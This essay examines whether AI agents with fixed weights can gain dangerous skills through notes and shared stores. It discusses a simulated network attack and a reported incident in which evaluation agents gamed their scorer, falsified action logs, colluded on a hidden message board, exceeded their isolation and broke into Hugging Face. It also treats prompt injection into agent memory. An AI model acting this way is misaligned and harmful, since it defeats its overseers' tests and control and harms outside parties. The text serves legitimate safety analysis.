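In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) treat the curse as one case of a wider weakness. The title comes from experiments in the 1920s in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, and ignored the food and water in it. Later, when they were hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right places, so they had learned where the food and water were before that knowledge was useful to them. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training usually fails to give models this ability. Models learn what helps with their training task, and often can't use the same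 experience for a different task. A model may fail to combine two facts that it learned from separate documents, or to answer in one language what it learned in another. An agent that passed an object on its way through a maze may be unable to find it later.

A store keeps the whole experience, including details that nobody needed at the time. Lampinen and colleagues found that, in many cases where those details later mattered, models given the relevant past experiences to read in both training and testing generalised better than models that relied on their weights alone. An earlier study led by Lampinen in 2025 found that language models that had already been through ordinary training could draw some conclusions from text in their context that they missed after fine-tuning on it.

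Developers can try to repair the weights by adding reversed sentences to the training data. But the sentence about Olive Penhale has many other implications, such as that Tarnwick has a mayor and that anyone else who claims the post this year is mistaken. Someone has to guess in advance which implications will matter and write training examples for them, whereas a model with a store can look up the sentence and work out the relevant implication when a question is asked.

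This result is limited as evidence about real systems in two ways. Lampinen and colleagues used an *oracle*, software that always supplied the right experience, whereas a real search can miss it. The models' weights also still had to supply the skill of using what was retrieved, which the models learned best when their training included examples with both some information and a chance to use it in the same piece of text.

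Training does not always fail in this way. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models trained on the code of some functions could later carry out those functions without seeing the code, so training had moved a procedure from a written description into the weights. However, the success rate in such experiments is usually low.

Xu and colleagues reply that perfect retrieval only brings out abilities already in the weights, which is the case where *a* is close to 1 and their theorem sets no minimum. This is fair, but it concedes a lot, because a store may then work as well as training wherever a model already has the general ability it needs, and for reversed questions it works better. The comparison with the diary is also less convincing, since a present-day model that has "absorbed" a sentence can't use it everywhere.

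### Forgetting, mistakes and computing costs

New training changes weights that older abilities depend on, so a model can lose one thing as it learns another. Tang and colleagues saw this *forgetting* when they tried a simpler order of training, fine-tuning the reward-trained model directly on new documents. It scored 30.3%, below the 32.9% of a model that had never had the reward training, so learning the documents had apparently wiped out the skill it had gained from reward. When they fine-tuned first and added the skill vector afterwards, the score was 44.6%. Peng and colleagues' small model likewise lost much of what it had memorised when it learned a second search rule. Adding an entry to a store leaves the old ones intact, though it may make them harder to find.

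Training can also make a model worse at tasks that differ from its training material. Yao and colleagues tested a rival method that trains a module to write accurate reflections. On MBPP, this method lowered the Llama agent's score from 47.6% to 42.8%. They suspect the training problems didn't match the test.

Mistakes are usually easier to correct in a store than in the weights. Suppose an agent picks up a wrong lesson on Tuesday and its owner notices on Friday. If the lesson is in a note, she can delete the note. If it is in the weights, she can restore Monday's version, but the agent will lose whatever it learned on Wednesday and Thursday.

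Xu and colleagues think that weights are better than a store when someone is attacking the agent. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and if the agent saves them as a note, they may influence every later session. If each piece of outside material has a probability *p* of planting an instruction, the probability that the store contains at least one after *m* pieces is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*, which is 63% when *p* is one in a thousand and *m* is a thousand. The owner may then have to search an enormous store for the bad entry, whereas restoring an earlier version of the weights takes a predictable amount of work.

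The formula assumes that nobody finds and removes the planted text. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained on its own records could also learn the attacker's instructions. They propose recording where each lesson came from, keeping earlier versions of the weights, and blocking any update that makes the agent do worse on tests. These precautions are sensible, but an owner could take nearly all of them with a store too. I expect the advantage to depend more on how well she keeps her records than on whether the lessons are in the weights or in a store.

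Computing costs depend on how often the agent uses what it has learned. Tang and colleagues measured how long it took to train their model by reward on new documents:

| Method, on the first ten LooGLE documents | Accuracy | Reward training per new document, on eight A100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 32.9% | None |
| Fine-tuning, then short reward training | 38.2% | 33 minutes |
| Fine-tuning, then long reward training | 46.2% | 91 minutes |
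| Fine-tuning, then the skill vector | 44.6% | None |

The documents average a little over 21,000 tokens, which many models can read in one go. Training for an hour and a half on eight data-centre chips is therefore hard to justify for a document that an agent needs only once. Training makes more sense for something the agent uses thousands of times a day, because a model that reads the text has to process it again each time. Training may not need much material either. Yao and colleagues' module scored 81.7% on HumanEval after training on 500 examples and 82.9% after more than 8,000.

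### What remains without the text

Training has an advantage that better searching and better notes can't remove. If researchers withhold the store, a trained model keeps what it gained from its new weights, while a frozen model can do only what it could do at release.

How much changing the weights matters depends on how often the agent lacks the text when it needs it. An agent may lose access to its files, but a more common problem is probably that nothing prompts it to search, as with the invented harbour's rule about medicine. A model trained on the rules might recall that one without searching. It might also fail to, since the reversal curse shows that a model can learn a fact in one direction and be unable to recall it in the other.

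The other advantages are matters of degree. A trained model saves the time of reading and interpreting stored material, and may need fewer examples than a store would. It may also be more accurate on new combinations. In ReTTT, lessons worked better in the weights than in the context, but with the Kalamang sentences the better method depended on the model. These differences can shrink or reverse as models get better at using what they read, and *a* in the theorem is one measure of this ability.

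For any single frozen model, however, only better notes can raise *a*. Developers can raise it further by training the next model, but that changes the weights. A frozen agent could therefore reach a limit in a field whose rules it can neither work out from examples nor follow when they are written down. CL-bench suggests looking for this limit in fields with unfamiliar rules, because models often misapplied such rules even when given them.

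Xu and colleagues propose a test that could find such a ceiling. An agent would work in one field over many sessions, encountering the field's concepts separately, and then answer questions that combine them in new ways. They predict that an agent that only retrieves will do no better after a hundred sessions than after one, but they don't report running the test. A fair version would let the agent write down general rules as well as cases, and would train a second agent on the same experience. If the first agent kept improving, its notes would be producing some of the improvement that Xu and colleagues think requires changing the weights.

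## Does dangerous autonomy depend on new skills or on new information?

Suppose Xu's test showed that a frozen agent eventually stops improving in an unfamiliar field, however many notes it keeps. This limit would make people safer only if serious harm required skills beyond it. If lesser skills were enough, the agent could still do serious harm.

People who conclude that frozen models are safe because they can't learn, as the University of Bath's announcement did, rely on something like this argument:

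1. An AI system could cause serious harm over many steps without human direction only if it had skills that its training did not give it.
2. A system with fixed weights can't gain a new skill from text, whether it finds the text or writes it.
3. So a system with fixed weights can't cause serious harm in this way.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But the premise that text can't supply a skill is doubtful, because agents with fixed weights have written down procedures that helped them with versions of a task they hadn't practised on. Even if that premise were true, the argument would fail if the skills a model already has were enough to do serious harm.

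The argument depends heavily on which harms count as serious. An agent might have enough skill to steal a company's data but far too little to threaten a country, so the argument could be wrong about theft but still hold for war. It also covers only what a system can do, and a system that can do something harmful might almost never do it.

### Four things that go into a harmful act

Consider a locksmith who turns to burglary. Four different things could help her:

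- *Trained skill.* She can already open most common locks.
- *Found information.* She reads online that a family is away until Sunday.
- *A worked-out method.* At the house she finds a lock she can't open, looks around, and sees that she can reach an open window from the garage roof.
- *Kept skill.* After ten burglaries she is faster and better at spotting open windows, and she brings this ability to the eleventh.

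A frozen model's trained skills are stored in its weights. The information it finds and the methods it works out during a run are needed only until the run ends, so the context can hold them. A new skill that the model keeps for later runs has to be saved as text or scripts in an external store, because the weights can't change.

The dispute about notes and practice is mostly about skills that an agent learns after training and retains. If an agent can do harm with the skills it already has from training, some information it finds and a method it works out on the spot, it doesn't need to retain any new skills, so its inability to practise would not protect anyone.

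In practice, it is hard to separate an agent's trained skills from the methods it works out itself. An agent that combines two familiar techniques in a new order has worked out a method, but its ability to combine them came from training.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built an imitation company network called The Last Ones to test whether an agent could carry out a whole attack. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps in nine groups and aims to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

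Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws came from training. AISI built the network itself, so during each run the model had to find out which machines were on it and how to get into them. It also had to choose a route and recover from mistakes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the runs as independent of one another, so the model doesn't seem to have kept anything from one run to the next. Trained skill, information found during the run, and the ability to plan and recover from mistakes were therefore enough, without any skill kept from earlier runs.

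Neither publication mentions any change to the weights during an attempt, and developers don't normally train a model while someone is testing it. The weights did change between tests, because AISI later received a newer *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved at a later stage of its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily produce that gap. However, the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

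A model can become much better at a long attack without gaining any new kind of skill. Suppose each of the 32 steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole attack then succeeds with probability *p*^32:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

On these assumptions, raising the success rate of each step by only about two percentage points doubles the completion rate from 30% to 60%. Real attempts don't fit the assumptions exactly, because an agent can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. Still, making familiar skills more reliable can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Skill files can also make agents more reliable at tasks they already sometimes complete, as Jiang's experiments did.

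Extra computation had a similar effect. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. Attempts this long don't fit in a model's context, so software summarized earlier parts of the record as the agent worked. Patel complained that such summaries lose important reasons, but enough information survived for the agent to finish. A model with fixed weights can therefore do more when its owner lets it run longer, and a short test may greatly understate what it can do.

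The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it access, but AISI can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The test covered only part of dangerous autonomy, since the model chose its own steps but people chose the target.

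### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the open internet.

Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says that no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to score, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, which became a message board. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives an independent account in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).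 One of its three investigators was Ryan Greenblatt, who had disagreed with Patel about learning on the job.

METR found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained control of parts of its working systems and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four private collections of code.

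OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks most of them were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get information.

The agents were also misinformed. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out the answers the scorer expected. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check. If so, the agents could have handed in their answers and received full marks, and knowing this might have prevented most of what followed.

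The two cases sort as follows:

| Ingredient | Simulated network | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Trained skill | Finding and exploiting software flaws | The same, with training in persistence and in working with other agents |
| Found information | The machines on an invented network and how to get into them | Login details that people had left exposed online, and the existence of other agents |
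| Worked-out method | A route through the network | Ways to use flaws that nobody had reported before, and ways to divide up the work |
| Kept skill | Apparently none | Notes and programs on the board, and perhaps habits from earlier training |

The Hugging Face attack comes closer to dangerous autonomy than the simulation, because the agents chose the target and the defenders were real. People would disagree about whether the harm was serious. The intrusion was large, but nobody has reported that it injured anyone or shut down an essential service.

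METR's account has limits too. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to use an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and the investigators caught it making mistakes. OpenAI's own investigation found the same broad course of events, so that part is well supported, but METR's counts of motives and methods are less certain.

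### What the agents kept

The agents used the board as an external store, much as an office uses shared files. About ten hours after one agent started the main board, another arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent handed over the project by posting its notes, and neither agent needed new weights for this. The second agent read the notes, skipped an inspection that they recorded as already done, and went on to assign work to many of the others.

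Methods spread in the same way. Some agents found a way to falsify the record of their actions, which they thought might fool the scorer. At least three seem to have worked this out independently, but few others copied them until another agent posted a working program they could reuse. At least 30 agents had tried the technique by the end of 9 July, and METR eventually found clear signs of it in 96 transcripts.

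A package like this is very close to a skill file. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, so nearly all the others could understand and run a program that one agent could write. The agents already knew how to program, but the package saved them the work of discovering the method.

The store could also help a different model. On 19 July, agents running another internal OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of a system inside OpenAI. These agents got information and a finished tool from the earlier work, but already had the skill to use both from their own training.

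METR thinks the agents probably achieved some things together that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with a very long run. One reason was that some agents took risks for the group, trying experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing and arranging for the results to reach the board. The agents could then act on what hundreds of others had tried, although no individual agent had become more skilled.

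Byrnes predicted that frozen models could not build new sciences, however long they worked together. Four days is too short to test that prediction, but the agents did invent some useful practices in that time. One agent set up a mailbox because the main list of messages had grown too long to read, and others copied the idea. Later, after some agents had posted under other agents' names, agents began signing their messages with a cryptographic code.

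The agents were worse at explaining things they didn't understand. The computers they ran on restarted from time to time, and the agents spent days trying to predict when. They announced patterns too confidently, and the next restarts proved them wrong. Models also scored lowest on this kind of task in CL-bench.

### Did the weights change?

OpenAI calls the July runs evaluations. Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed during an evaluation, but neither OpenAI nor METR confirms that they were fixed in this case.

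The model's weights had certainly changed before the July attack. In May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another in the same store of software packages. OpenAI trained the model that led the attack while this earlier message board existed. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents. In one of the training runs that produced the model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised sharing rose sharply.

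On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the store after an outage and happened to erase every message on the old board. If the agents' habit of cooperating had depended entirely on those messages, it should have disappeared, but by 8 July the agents had a new board.

One explanation is that training had left the habit in the weights. OpenAI thinks training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents. But capable agents with impossible tasks and access to a shared store might also have come up with the idea on their own, as agents did in May with no earlier board to copy. The agent that started the main board in July reached the idea gradually, after noticing traces of other agents at work.

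Researchers could tell these explanations apart by retraining the model without the records of agents sharing notes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's case for such experiments, which would require access to the models and their training data. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, and OpenAI has since restricted access to the model.

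If training was responsible, the incident supports Patel's and Byrnes's view that lasting skills come from changing the weights. But it doesn't support the conclusion that frozen models are safe, because the agents would have had the relevant skills and habits before the July runs started, and would have needed only an opportunity and some information to use them.

The incident also doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and about 1,200 took part in the board. They had unusually large budgets and few safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software its customers use, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This is OpenAI's measurement of its own product. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when a company runs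 a very large number of agents.

### Work that needs hands

Breaking into a computer suits a frozen agent unusually well. Programmers have written a great deal about how computer systems work and fail, so models learn a lot about them in training. The work consists of reading and typing, and the agent can usually tell right away whether a step succeeded. Harmful work in a laboratory or a factory has few of these advantages.

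In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could help beginners do laboratory work that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. The trial involved people using AI, not AI systems acting alone, but it shows how far written advice can make up for a lack of practice.

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use language models. These were the leading models of mid-2025, without some of their usual safety filters. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Nobody gave them written procedures or showed them how to use the equipment.

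The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks:

| Group | People | Completed all three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 76 | 5 (6.6%) |
| Internet and language models | 77 | 4 (5.2%) |

Access to the best models of the time didn't noticeably help beginners finish. But with only nine successes in total, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit or harm.

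Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that a person with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from lowering the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

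The models did seem to help people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages. For 21 of those stages, the share of people who reached the stage was higher in the group with models. In one task, the people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average.

This is roughly what Ryle would have expected. Advice can tell a beginner what to do next, but it helps her much less with doing it well. People in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any language model. A video can show how an experienced person moves, which is hard to put into words.

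Bad information contributed to the failures, along with clumsy hands. In one task, models often recommended the wrong supplies or gave incorrect technical details. The trial didn't measure dexterity separately, and it can't show how many failures came from missing skill and how many from missing or wrong facts. Newer models might give people better facts without improving their manual skill.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through practice and from one another and can't fully write down. They suggested that if everyone stopped designing these weapons, some of this knowledge could be lost, and later designers would have to work it out again even if they had the documents.

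An autonomous AI system also can't do physical work on its own. It would need a robot that could do the work or a person who already had the skill and was willing to help. The claim that serious harm requires skills a model lacks is therefore much more plausible for physical work than for attacks on computers. Even for physical work, the system might not need to acquire the skill if it could get someone else to use theirs.

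### Opponents who adapt and fields nobody has written about

Attacks on computers may also require new skills when the defenders fight back. When Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, one of the agents still running mistook the resulting errors for signs of an overloaded service and planned to wait until it recovered. This was a poor response to a defender, but it is weak evidence because most of the agents, including all of the main organisers METR identified, had stopped more than a day earlier for reasons nobody has explained.

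Defenders can change a fact that an agent relies on, such as a password, and the agent can recover by finding the new one. They can also study how an agent behaves and set traps for it. All copies of a frozen model have the same habits, so a trap that catches one may catch many others. Notes could warn later agents about the trap, but if the defender changed it slightly, those agents would have to recognise the new version from the old warning. A person who had fallen for several such traps might develop a sense for them that she couldn't put into a note.

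Long projects in unfamiliar fields raise a similar problem. A five-year campaign to change a country's politics would give slow and confusing feedback, as Patel's podcast clips do, so the agent might store wrong lessons. A project that depended on new science would be harder still, since models often misapply unfamiliar rules even when given them in writing.

Neither obstacle requires the agent to learn everything through practice. Experts may have already written down some of the missing skill. In one set of cybersecurity tasks, files written by people helped an agent more than files based on its own practice. But experts can write useful advice only about situations they have met or can foresee, and an adaptive opponent tries to create situations they didn't foresee.

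### What each side can still say

A defender of the safety argument can accept everything that happened in the Hugging Face break-in and narrow the claim to threats to humanity. Such a threat would require an AI system to succeed for months or years against governments and companies trying to stop it, probably in many fields at once, including some that need physical skill. Nobody has shown that a frozen system could do this, and neither the simulated attack nor the July incident comes close to showing it.

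I find this version much more believable than the original, but much less reassuring. If it is right, a frozen system might still steal data or damage badly defended services, and many such attacks at once might do very serious harm. Safety would also depend on the model lacking particular skills, so people would have to know what those skills are and check that training hasn't already supplied them.

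Critics of the argument can reply that developers keep replacing frozen models with more skilled ones. Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level cybersecurity tasks, and Mythos Preview later succeeded at 73% of them. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Next year's models may therefore have the skills for an attack that this year's models can't carry out, and need only information such as an address and a password.

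This is a strong reply to anyone who finds the limits of today's models comforting, but it doesn't prove that models will gain every dangerous skill. AISI warns that its trend isn't guaranteed to continue, that it has few very long tasks to measure, and that results on undefended networks may not carry over to defended ones. Training has also improved models fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, which it can't do when the outcome depends on how a government responds.

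Defenders of the safety argument can reply that fixed weights let developers test each new model for dangerous skills before release. But testers must allow enough computation to reveal what the weights can do, and consider what many copies could do with a shared store. They must also run the tests safely, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while being tested.

When agents already have the skills to cause a harm, keeping information from them may protect people more than preventing the agents from learning. The remaining agents could no longer get into Hugging Face after the company revoked their access on 13 July. Erasing the agents' notes a week earlier had delayed them by about two days.
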